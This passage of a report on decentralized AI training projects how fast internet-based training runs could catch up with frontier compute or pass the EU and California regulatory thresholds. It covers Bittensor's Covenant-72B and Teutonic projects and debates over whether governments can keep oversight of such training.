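Epoch AI estimates that catching up would take five and a half years, probably because it used unrounded figures. A gap of about 2,000-fold would close in that time if it shrank fourfold a year. The 2026 gap is about 2,100-fold, so the same growth rates still give five and a half years, which moves the projected catch-up date from mid-2031 to mid-2032.

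| Decentralized growth per year | Frontier growth per year | Years from a gap of 1,000 | Years from a gap of 2,100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-fold | 5-fold | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| 12-fold | 5-fold | 7.9 | 8.7 |
| 8-fold | 5-fold | 15 | 16 |
| 5-fold | 4.6-fold | 83 | 92 |
| 5-fold | 5-fold | never | never |
| 8-fold | 2.5-fold | 5.9 | 6.6 |
| 5-fold | 2.5-fold | 10 | 11 |

How long decentralized runs would take to catch up depends much more on growth rates than on the size of the gap. If decentralized training compute grows 20-fold a year and frontier compute grows fivefold, doubling the gap adds only half a year. Cutting decentralized growth to eightfold a year roughly triples the wait.

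The row with 5-fold decentralized growth and 4.6-fold frontier growth uses the rates measured between 2024 and 2026. Its 92-year result is not a reliable forecast, because the two rates are so close that a small change in either one changes the result by decades. If the frontier grew fourfold a year instead, the result would be 34 years. To close the 2026 gap by the end of 2030, decentralized runs would have to grow about 34-fold a year if the frontier grew fivefold.

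The last two rows show what happens if frontier growth slows to 2.5-fold a year, the recent growth rate of AI chip sales. Some slowdown seems likely, because another five and a half years of fivefold growth would take the largest run to 7e30 FLOP. Training it in 100 days at 40% utilization would take about 2 billion H100-equivalents, about 130 times the world's stock at the end of 2025. To catch up, decentralized runs would have to grow from about 135 chips to the same size.

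Today's frontier is a much easier target. Decentralized runs would reach 1e27 FLOP in 2.6 years if their compute grew 20-fold a year and in 4.8 years if it grew fivefold, but frontier runs would be larger by then.

### How many chips could a network attract?

The formula assumes that growth continues. To judge whether it can, Epoch AI compared decentralized training with the world's stock of AI chips, the volunteer project Folding@home and the Bitcoin network.

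The chip stock was about 15.7 million H100-equivalents in late 2025, and much of it may sit idle for long periods. Covenant-72B used about 310, or 0.002%. If a network could get 1% of the stock and run it for 100 days at Covenant-72B's 22% utilization, it would do:

157,000 × 9.9e14 × 0.22 × 100 × 86,400 = 3.0e26 FLOP

That is about 600 times Covenant-72B's compute and nearly a third of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. But most of these chips are not for hire. OpenAI alone could use about 11% of them, and other large companies hold much of the rest for their own work. Companies with spare chips can also rent them out for cash, so a decentralized network has to outbid other customers. Epoch AI thinks that such networks will get only a fraction of the chips, and that this fraction is hard to estimate.

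There is some evidence that networks can attract more hardware than any decentralized run has used. Gensyn, a marketplace for AI computing, reported the equivalent of more than 5,000 H100s on the day its main network opened in April 2026, according to BlockEden.xyz. That is 16 times Covenant-72B's hardware. But listing a machine on a marketplace doesn't commit it to one training run for months, and no pretraining run of that size seems to have followed.

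### Folding@home

Folding@home simulates the movements of proteins on volunteers' computers. At its peak it reached 2.43e18 FLOP/s, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined at the time. Over 100 days, that speed would give:

2.43e18 × 100 × 86,400 = 2.1e25 FLOP

This is about what GPT-4 used, but the figure is generous. It assumes that a mix of consumer machines can train at full raw speed and that volunteers keep up their peak effort for more than three months. At 22% utilization, which Pluralis-8B achieved mostly on consumer hardware, the total falls to 4.6e24 FLOP. That is ten times Covenant-72B's compute and about 0.5% of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

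Folding@home's work was also easier to distribute, because volunteers' machines could run separate simulations, whereas machines training one model have to keep combining their results.

Chips have improved so much that about 1,100 B200s, at their peak 16-bit speed, would match the peak of Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing effort in history. A decentralized project could reach that speed with 135 participants the size of Covenant-72B's, but it would still be far from the frontier.

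### Bitcoin

Bitcoin shows how much hardware people will buy when a network pays them for running it. Epoch AI values the network's equipment at about $30 billion, based on a mining company's estimate that one exahash per second of capacity (a quintillion guesses per second at Bitcoin's puzzle) costs $30 million:

943 × $30 million = $28 billion

That would pay for roughly a gigawatt of AI data centre capacity, enough for a training run of 3e27 FLOP, about three times the estimated training compute of GPT-6 Astra.

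Mining machines can't train AI models because their chips can only do the one calculation Bitcoin requires. The mining company's assumptions imply that machines account for about $19 million of each $30 million, and buildings and power connections account for the rest. AI developers could reuse some of the buildings and power, but they would have to replace all the chips.

Bitcoin therefore shows that a decentralized network can pay for a lot of equipment if its currency is valuable enough, but not that the hardware is already available. The combined value of Bittensor's main tokens was only about $2.4 billion in spring 2026. To get $30 billion of AI chips, a network would need to persuade people that its tokens or its models were worth many times more than they are now.

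### Does Epoch AI's conclusion hold?

Epoch AI concludes from Folding@home and Bitcoin that decentralized networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger. With longer training, that growth would allow 50 to 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI does not expect the networks to catch up with the frontier this decade.

The range of 30 to 3,000 fits a network speed of around 1e17 FLOP/s, which is close to what Covenant-72B's own data imply. It doesn't fit Epoch AI's higher figure of 9e17 FLOP/s. Folding@home was less than three times as fast as Epoch AI's figure, and the Bitcoin-sized site would be about 390 times as fast.

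The timing is harder to defend. Epoch AI suggests that the current growth rate could last another 3 to 6 years, but at 20-fold a year the extra room would run out much sooner:

- 50 times as much compute: ln(50) ÷ ln(20) = 1.3 years
- 5,000 times as much compute: ln(5,000) ÷ ln(20) = 2.8 years

If the gap shrank fourfold a year, the formula gives three to six years for decentralized runs to catch up. The longer period could be right if the limit on network size also rose fivefold a year, but neither Folding@home nor Bitcoin gives any reason to expect that. If the limit stays the same, decentralized runs reach it within 2.8 years, while frontier runs are still about 20 times larger.

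Epoch AI's conclusion is therefore sound, and the case for it is stronger than the one Epoch AI made. Even matching the frontier's compute might not be enough, because Epoch AI extrapolates that a run across 10,000 nodes would learn only a sixth as much per operation. Making up that loss would take another 1.3 years at Epoch AI's growth rates, or 3.8 years if decentralized compute grew eightfold a year and frontier compute fivefold.

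Epoch AI nevertheless expects decentralized models not to trail very far behind, because training methods and hardware keep getting more efficient. However, frontier companies benefit from the same improvements.

### The investors' and developers' case

In *Welcome to DeAI Summer*, Jake Brukhman (2025) argues that experts wrote off decentralized training too early. He says they thought compressing the traffic between machines would ruin the training, but developers have since found ways to compress it without doing so. He expects networks to pool record amounts of compute by giving contributors a share in the models they train. Users would pay to run the models, and small investors who cannot buy into private AI companies would buy the networks' tokens. Brukhman has a financial interest in the field's success, since he runs CoinFund, an investment firm that has backed Gensyn, Prime Intellect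 and Pluralis.

This addresses the right problem, since decentralized projects lack chips and a model that earned money could pay for more of them. But CoinFund also wants the models to be open, which makes earning money difficult because anyone can run a fully open model without paying the people who trained it. *Our Investment in Pluralis* (Brukhman, Braathen and Sharma) describes the goal as AI that is "a public good on open, decentralized networks".

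Pluralis might get around this by splitting the model between contributors. Fortune (2025) reported that Pluralis's investors were willing to fund the approach even though it was unlikely to succeed.

Brukhman's forecasts have been too optimistic. In July 2025 he thought it very likely that someone would demonstrate decentralized pretraining of a 100-billion-parameter model that year, and he expected models with several hundred billion parameters by the end of the year. The largest model in decentralized training that autumn was Covenant-72B. Orion-100B reached 100 billion parameters in 2026, but only in a brief test.

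In a January 2026 column for CoinDesk, he was more careful about individual projects. He wrote that most decentralized training systems were still in development and that many token designs would fail, but that "the direction is clear".

In July, *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (Brukhman, 2026) described decentralized training as a third competitor that was closing the gap faster than either the United States or China. The claim had some support at the time, since the gap between the largest known decentralized and frontier runs had shrunk eightfold over the previous year. Two months later, GPT-6 Astra doubled the gap.

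The developers' original ambitions were just as large. Alexander Long, who founded Pluralis, argued in *Decentralized Training Looms* (2024) that training on loosely connected consumer machines, if feasible, would open a path to models several orders of magnitude larger. Pluralis has since shown that such training is feasible for a model with 8.6 billion parameters. After finishing INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect described frontier-sized models as the next step, but it later trained the larger INTELLECT-3 in a centralized setting.

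Other supporters doubt that catching up is necessary. In October 2026 the Decentralization Research Center published a survey of alternatives to concentrated AI, based on 36 interviews with people who build or study them. It found that frontier-scale training and chip manufacturing were still concentrated, but that working alternatives existed everywhere else and did not depend on matching the frontier.

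### Jack Clark's reading

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes the newsletter Import AI, has followed decentralized training for years and has a better forecasting record. In April 2025, he predicted a run with 70 to 100 billion parameters by December (Import AI, 2025). He was about right, as Covenant-72B was under way by then.

His earlier prediction of a 30-billion-parameter run by April 2025 is more doubtful, because INTELLECT-2, which he counted as confirming it, was only a post-training run. Both forecasts were about parameter counts, which have been much easier to increase than training tokens.

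Clark (2026), in *Import AI 439*, thinks decentralized runs will probably not match frontier compute, but that they could become far larger and let many more people help develop capable models. By his count, only about five companies can afford to compete at the frontier. He calls decentralized training a "political technology" because it would let universities, governments and other groups pool their computers, and he thinks it matters more the closer it gets to the frontier.

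In Import AI in March 2026, Jack Clark called Covenant-72B impressive but still "a long way from the frontier", because it was trained on roughly 160 chips, while a frontier model uses tens or hundreds of thousands. He could imagine decentralized projects supplying many of the models that run on people's own devices, while the largest private models run in data centres.

This seems the most reasonable of the published views. Clark works for a company that decentralized training might one day compete with, but he bases his doubts on the number of chips, which anyone can check.

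### Covenant AI leaves Bittensor

Bittensor's Subnet 3 is a good test of the optimists' plans because it produced the largest decentralized run and then announced a much larger one. Subnets are separate projects on the Bittensor network, each with its own token.

On 10 April 2026, a month after announcing Covenant-72B, Covenant AI left Bittensor, where it had run three subnets. Within hours, its founder, Sam Dare, sold about 37,000 of the network's tokens for roughly $10 million, according to BlockEden.xyz. Dare accused Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves, known online as Const, of controlling the network. TAO Times' *Breaking of the Covenant* calls the accusations unjustified and notes that Dare left just as the model had brought the subnet wide attention.

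Other people restarted the subnets from Covenant AI's open-source code, but Subnet 3 had lost the only team that had trained a model of that size over the internet.

### Teutonic's plan for a trillion parameters

Steeves rebuilt Subnet 3 within days and renamed it Teutonic. He promised to train a 1-billion-parameter model in a week and a 30-billion-parameter model in a month. He also said "We are going to train 1 Trillion", as quoted in TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking*. BlockEden.xyz reported that the trillion-parameter run would take place in mid-to-late May.

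BlockEden.xyz doubted the schedule, partly because a model 14 times larger would have to exchange 14 times as much data at each step. But Steeves had already dropped the method that required those exchanges. He thought Covenant AI's system, which he said he had originally written, was too limited because it tied everyone to the same hardware. Teutonic instead ran a contest in which anyone could try to improve the current best model, called the king. Whoever held the top position received all the subnet's rewards until somebody beat their model.

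The contest avoids the bandwidth problem, but each contestant must train the entire model. Ordinary training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter for the model, its gradients and the optimizer state. A trillion-parameter model would need 16 terabytes, so each contestant would need at least about 90 B200s with 180 gigabytes each.

Macrocosmos had already tried a similar contest on another Bittensor subnet. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) reports that the contest produced models of up to 14 billion parameters in 2024. According to the paper, its core problems were that each contestant had to fit the whole model on their own machines and that the winner took all the rewards. Macrocosmos then switched to splitting the model between machines, as it did for Orion-100B.

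### What Teutonic trained

| Plan | What followed |
|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters in a week | finished in April 2026 |
| 30 billion in a month | a 24-billion-parameter model announced on 2 May, no finished model known |
| 1 trillion, planned for May | no finished model known |
| 10 billion | Teutonic-I 10B, with 8.6 billion parameters, trained June to August |
| 110 billion | untrained starting model published in August |

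The April model was also called Teutonic-I, and TAO Daily's *Everything Bittensor Shipped in 7 Days* reports that a 3.3-billion-parameter Teutonic-III followed it immediately. Early in May, Steeves announced the 24-billion-parameter model. TAO Daily's *Teutonic (SN3) Is Cooking a 24B Looped Transformer* explains that the model passes each token through the same layers several times, so it does more arithmetic per parameter than usual.

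Later that month, TAO Daily's *Connito just released their whitepaper* stated that Teutonic had proved the network could train models with more than 80 billion parameters. No known finished model or token count supports this claim. An 80-billion-parameter model would need 1 trillion tokens to match Covenant-72B's compute, and Teutonic was less than a month old when work began on the 24-billion-parameter model.

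The August version of Teutonic-I is the best documented. Dendrite Holdings describes 2,163 duels over 70 days, in which an automatic evaluator compared each challenger with the king on the same text. The challenger won only if its average prediction error was lower by more than 0.0015, with a statistical test to rule out luck. Only 203 challengers won, so more than nine in ten attempts added nothing to the model, whereas the Covenant-72B run rejected about three in ten updates.

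Teutonic-I is a decentralized run only in a loose sense, because its contestants trained separately instead of pooling their compute. They built on one another's finished models but never combined updates from several machines as the participants in Covenant-72B did.

The number of training tokens is unknown. Dendrite Holdings mentions more than 4 trillion tokens, but that was the pool of text used to evaluate the models. It is also unclear whether the contest began with an untrained model or a pretrained one.

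A rough calculation shows what a compute record would have required. The best king won its crown on 1 August, 60 days into the contest. To match Covenant-72B in that time, the successive winners would have had to average:

4.8e23 ÷ (60 × 86,400) = 9.3e16 FLOP/s

That would have required each winner in turn to run about 100 B200s at 40% utilization. The GPUs would have cost roughly $12,000 a day, which a contestant who expected to win could conceivably have paid. But a challenger needed only a very small improvement to replace the current winner, so it had little reason to train for that long.

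Teutonic-I scored 75.3% on MMLU, against 67.1% for Covenant-72B, with less than an eighth as many parameters. This comparison may be unreliable because Dendrite Holdings does not document whether the contestants' training text included test questions.

Teutonic's next model is nominally larger than Covenant-72B. *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*, greyAll's copy of the model's description, lists 110 billion parameters, of which about 7.3 billion are active for each token. In August the parameters were all still random numbers. Training the model on 1.1 trillion tokens, the same number used for Covenant-72B, would take 4.8e22 FLOP, a tenth of Covenant-72B's compute and less than INTELLECT-1 used in 2024.

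## How far are decentralized runs from the compute thresholds in law?

Covenant-72B used nearly five times the compute at which the European Commission usually treats a model as general-purpose. But the European Union's threshold for systemic risk is 21 times the compute Covenant-72B used, and California's threshold for a frontier model is 210 times as much.

The legal thresholds are fixed numbers of operations, so decentralized runs can reach them without narrowing the gap with frontier runs. If both grew fivefold a year, the gap would stay at 2,100-fold, but the largest decentralized run would pass the EU's systemic-risk threshold in about two years. By then, the largest frontier run would use about 2e28 FLOP.

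### The three thresholds

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk", meaning risks from the most advanced models that could affect the whole EU market. Regulators presume that a model has the "high impact capabilities" that put it in this group if its training used more than 1e25 FLOP in total, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. A developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can also place a model that used less compute in this group.

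The lower figure of 1e23 FLOP comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A model above that level counts as general-purpose if it can generate text, speech, images or video, unless it can only do a narrow range of tasks. The Commission chose 1e23 FLOP as typical for a model with 1 billion parameters trained on a lot of data. At the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, such a model would be trained on about 17 trillion tokens. The guidelines are not binding on developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

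California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and sets a threshold of 1e26 operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run.

### Did the thresholds change in 2026?

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change the 1e25 threshold. According to Euronews (2025), the technology lobby group CCIA had complained that the proposal missed a chance to raise an "outdated" threshold.

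The Commission can itself change the threshold through a delegated act. In February 2026, its priorities for the year included a review of the threshold (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). By April it had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had asked for one (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). No update is known to have followed.

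The 1e23 figure was still current in late July, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). On 2 August the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models.

California's Department of Technology has to review the definitions in SB 53 every year and may recommend changes, according to the National Law Review. There is no known change to the 1e26 figure so far.

### Where the runs fall

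The table gives each run's compute as a multiple or fraction of each threshold, with two frontier models for comparison.

| Run | Training compute (FLOP) | Relative to 1e23 | Relative to 1e25 | Relative to 1e26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 6.0e22 | 0.6 | 1/170 | 1/1,700 |
| Consilience 40B (2025) | 2.9e23 | 2.9 | 1/35 | 1/350 |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 2.6e22 | 0.26 | 1/390 | 1/3,900 |
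| Covenant-72B (2026) | 4.8e23 | 4.8 | 1/21 | 1/210 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1e25 | 210 | 2.1 | 1/4.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | about 1e27 | 10,000 | 100 | 10 |

INTELLECT-1 was 170 times below the systemic-risk threshold of 1e25 FLOP, and Covenant-72B was 21 times below it, though the gap to the frontier probably widened between the two runs. The distance to the threshold is much better known than the gap to the frontier because it depends only on the decentralized run. Counting the rejected updates in the Covenant-72B run as training could raise its total to as much as 6.9e23 FLOP, which is still 14 times below the threshold.

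Passing 1e23 FLOP is common. In May 2025, Epoch AI counted at least 324 models that had probably done so.

The 1e23 FLOP test is also only indicative. Consilience used almost three times that much compute, but its score on the MMLU exam was about what guessing would earn. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model above the threshold is not general-purpose if it cannot competently do a wide range of tasks. A model below the threshold can also be general-purpose, so Teutonic-I, which scored higher on MMLU than Covenant-72B, could count even if its training used less than 1e23 FLOP.

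### What the law would require

Covenant-72B is probably a general-purpose model under the guidelines, since it writes text and scored close to well-known conventional models. The AI Act's duties apply to it only if someone has supplied it in the EU as part of a commercial activity, which can include giving it away. It is not obvious how this condition applies to a model trained in exchange for token rewards.

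If the Act applies, the model's developer needs a policy for complying with copyright law and must publish a summary of the training data. Developers of general-purpose models normally have to keep technical documentation too, but free and open-source models are exempt if their parameters, architecture and instructions for use are public.

That exemption ends for models with systemic risk. Under the amended law, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the developer of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 1e25 FLOP, or of learning that the model will pass it. The developer must also test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from cyberattack.

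The last duty would be awkward for a run like Covenant-72B, whose participants owned the hardware and each held a full copy of the model. The Act also assumes there is a "provider", a person or organisation that develops a model, or has it developed, and releases it under its own name. Covenant AI fits that description. A network with no organiser might not have a provider, but no large run has been organised that way yet.

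Under California law, anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 1e26 operations is a frontier developer. An analysis by the California State Assembly says that every such developer must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat. The most demanding duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Decentralized projects are far below that. Kryś and colleagues estimate that the best-known startups in the field had raised about $145 million in venture capital between them by mid-2025.

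### Fine-tuning a model that someone else trained

Legal thresholds count any pretraining done in a data centre, which the yearly series of decentralized runs leaves out. INTELLECT-2's decentralized reinforcement learning probably used about 6e21 FLOP, but training the Alibaba model it started from had already used about 3.5e24. Together, these put the finished model only about a factor of three below the EU's systemic-risk threshold, much closer than Covenant-72B.

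The law firm Slaughter and May explains that, under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. INTELLECT-2 used about 0.2% of the compute used to train Alibaba's model, so Prime Intellect does not become responsible for everything Alibaba did.

If the original model has systemic risk and its training compute is unknown, the cutoff is a third of 1e25 FLOP, or about 3.3e24 FLOP. That is about seven times the compute of Covenant-72B, the largest decentralized run to date.

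### When could a decentralized run reach 1e25 or 1e26?

The catch-up formula also works for a legal threshold, except that a threshold does not grow, so only the decentralized growth rate matters. For 1e25 FLOP at fivefold growth, starting from Covenant-72B:

ln(21) ÷ ln(5) = 3.04 ÷ 1.61 = 1.9 years

The table uses the recent growth rate of fivefold a year and Epoch AI's longer-term rate of 20-fold a year. Its estimates start either from March 2026, when Covenant AI presented the model, or from December 2026, because no larger run is known to have appeared in between.

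| Yearly growth | Threshold | Years needed | Counting from March 2026 | Counting from December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 1e25 | 1.9 | early 2028 | late 2028 |
| 5-fold | 1e26 | 3.3 | mid-2029 | spring 2030 |
| 20-fold | 1e25 | 1.0 | March 2027 | December 2027 |
| 20-fold | 1e26 | 1.8 | end of 2027 | September 2028 |

All these dates assume steady growth, although decentralized compute has so far grown in jumps. They also assume that enough hardware will be available for a larger run and that training will still work with many more participants.

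The March 2027 date already looks unlikely. At Covenant-72B's speed per participant, a run of 1e25 FLOP in 81 days would need about 360 participants with eight B200s each:

1e25 ÷ (4.0e15 × 81 × 86,400) = 360

Covenant-72B had about 17 at a time. A run of that size would have to start before the end of December 2026 to finish by mid-March, and there is no sign of one.

Growth could also be slower than fivefold a year. If no larger run appears by the end of 2026, growth since INTELLECT-1 will have averaged 2.7-fold a year. At that rate, the largest run would reach 1e25 in early 2030 and 1e26 in mid-2032.

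Money is a smaller obstacle to reaching 1e25 FLOP than to matching the frontier. At about $900 a day per participant, the hardware for a 1e25 FLOP run would cost roughly $26 million, less than a fifth of the venture capital those startups had raised by mid-2025. A 1e26 FLOP run would cost about $260 million at the same efficiency, nearly twice what they had raised.

A decentralized run of 1e25 FLOP is also fairly plausible technically, since Epoch AI thinks known methods could reach 1.5e25 FLOP over ordinary internet links. A network with Folding@home's peak speed would need nearly 50% utilization to pass 1e25 FLOP in 100 days, over twice what Pluralis-8B achieved. A network with as much money invested in it as Bitcoin could also pass 1e26 FLOP.

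A decentralized run could therefore plausibly pass 1e25 FLOP before 2030, though it is very unlikely to catch up with the frontier by then. Reaching 1e26 FLOP by then is also possible, but training compute would have to keep growing at close to the recent rate for more than three years.

### Will the most powerful models stay visible?

Several experts think decentralized training will do little to stop governments from knowing who is building frontier models. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments can use computing power to oversee AI, told Transformer that fears about this are overstated. Only about a dozen companies own enough data centre computing power to train a frontier model, even by splitting the training between sites. Those companies' chip purchases and construction projects are hard to miss.

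This argument is mostly about training across a company's own sites. For ordinary computers linked over the internet, Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, told Transformer that frontier training was almost impossible because the connections were too slow and unreliable. Epoch AI was later more optimistic about the connections but reached a similar conclusion, because it doubted that such networks could collect enough chips. The compute gap supports both conclusions, since a project that used 135 chips is not close to training a frontier model.

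Reinforcement learning could weaken this argument, as Transformer acknowledges, because it needs less communication between chips than pretraining does. If its share of total compute grows a lot, large buildings and fibre links could become less necessary. Erdil cautioned that nobody understood this kind of training very well yet.

### Problems below the frontier

Kryś and colleagues are more worried, although they too expect the largest companies to stay ahead and export controls on chips to remain useful. They think decentralized training can cause problems without matching the frontier, because it helps powerful capabilities spread to more people and makes training harder for governments to detect.

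They also worry about whether anyone could shut down a dangerous model. Publishing a model's parameters already makes this harder, but running a large model for many users still takes specialised hardware, usually in a data centre that a government can find. If a network with no central operator could both train and run a model, there would be no obvious person to hold responsible or place to intervene.

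They do not argue that decentralized training is bad overall. It could keep control of AI from concentrating in a few companies and let people contribute private data without handing it over. They also accept that governments may not need to intervene if decentralized models stay far behind and society develops good enough defences.

The two sides mostly disagree about which models matter. If the concern is the few most powerful models, the ratio to the frontier is the right measure, and governments have little reason to worry about internet training for now. But decentralized runs are getting closer to any fixed level of capability, which matters more if the concern is every model above that level. Epoch AI similarly says that decentralized projects limit which models governments can regulate through large data centres.

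Compute thresholds are only a rough guide to capability. The European Commission itself calls training compute an "imperfect proxy", and better methods let newer models do more with the same compute. DeepSeek v3 used about 3.3e24 FLOP, a third of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. If the compute used in decentralized runs grows fivefold a year from March 2026, a decentralized run would match DeepSeek v3's compute in the spring of 2027.

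Lawmakers could raise their thresholds to keep them above decentralized runs, and also to limit how many models regulators must oversee. In 2025 Epoch AI projected that there would be about 30 notable models above 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030, which could be more than regulators can handle. Its estimates for 2030 ranged from 61 to 528, depending mainly on investment.

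Raising a threshold tenfold would add only 1.4 years before the first decentralized run exceeds it if the compute of such runs grows fivefold a year, or about nine months if it grows 20-fold. It would also remove the presumption of systemic risk from every model whose training compute falls between the old and new thresholds, including those trained in ordinary data centres.
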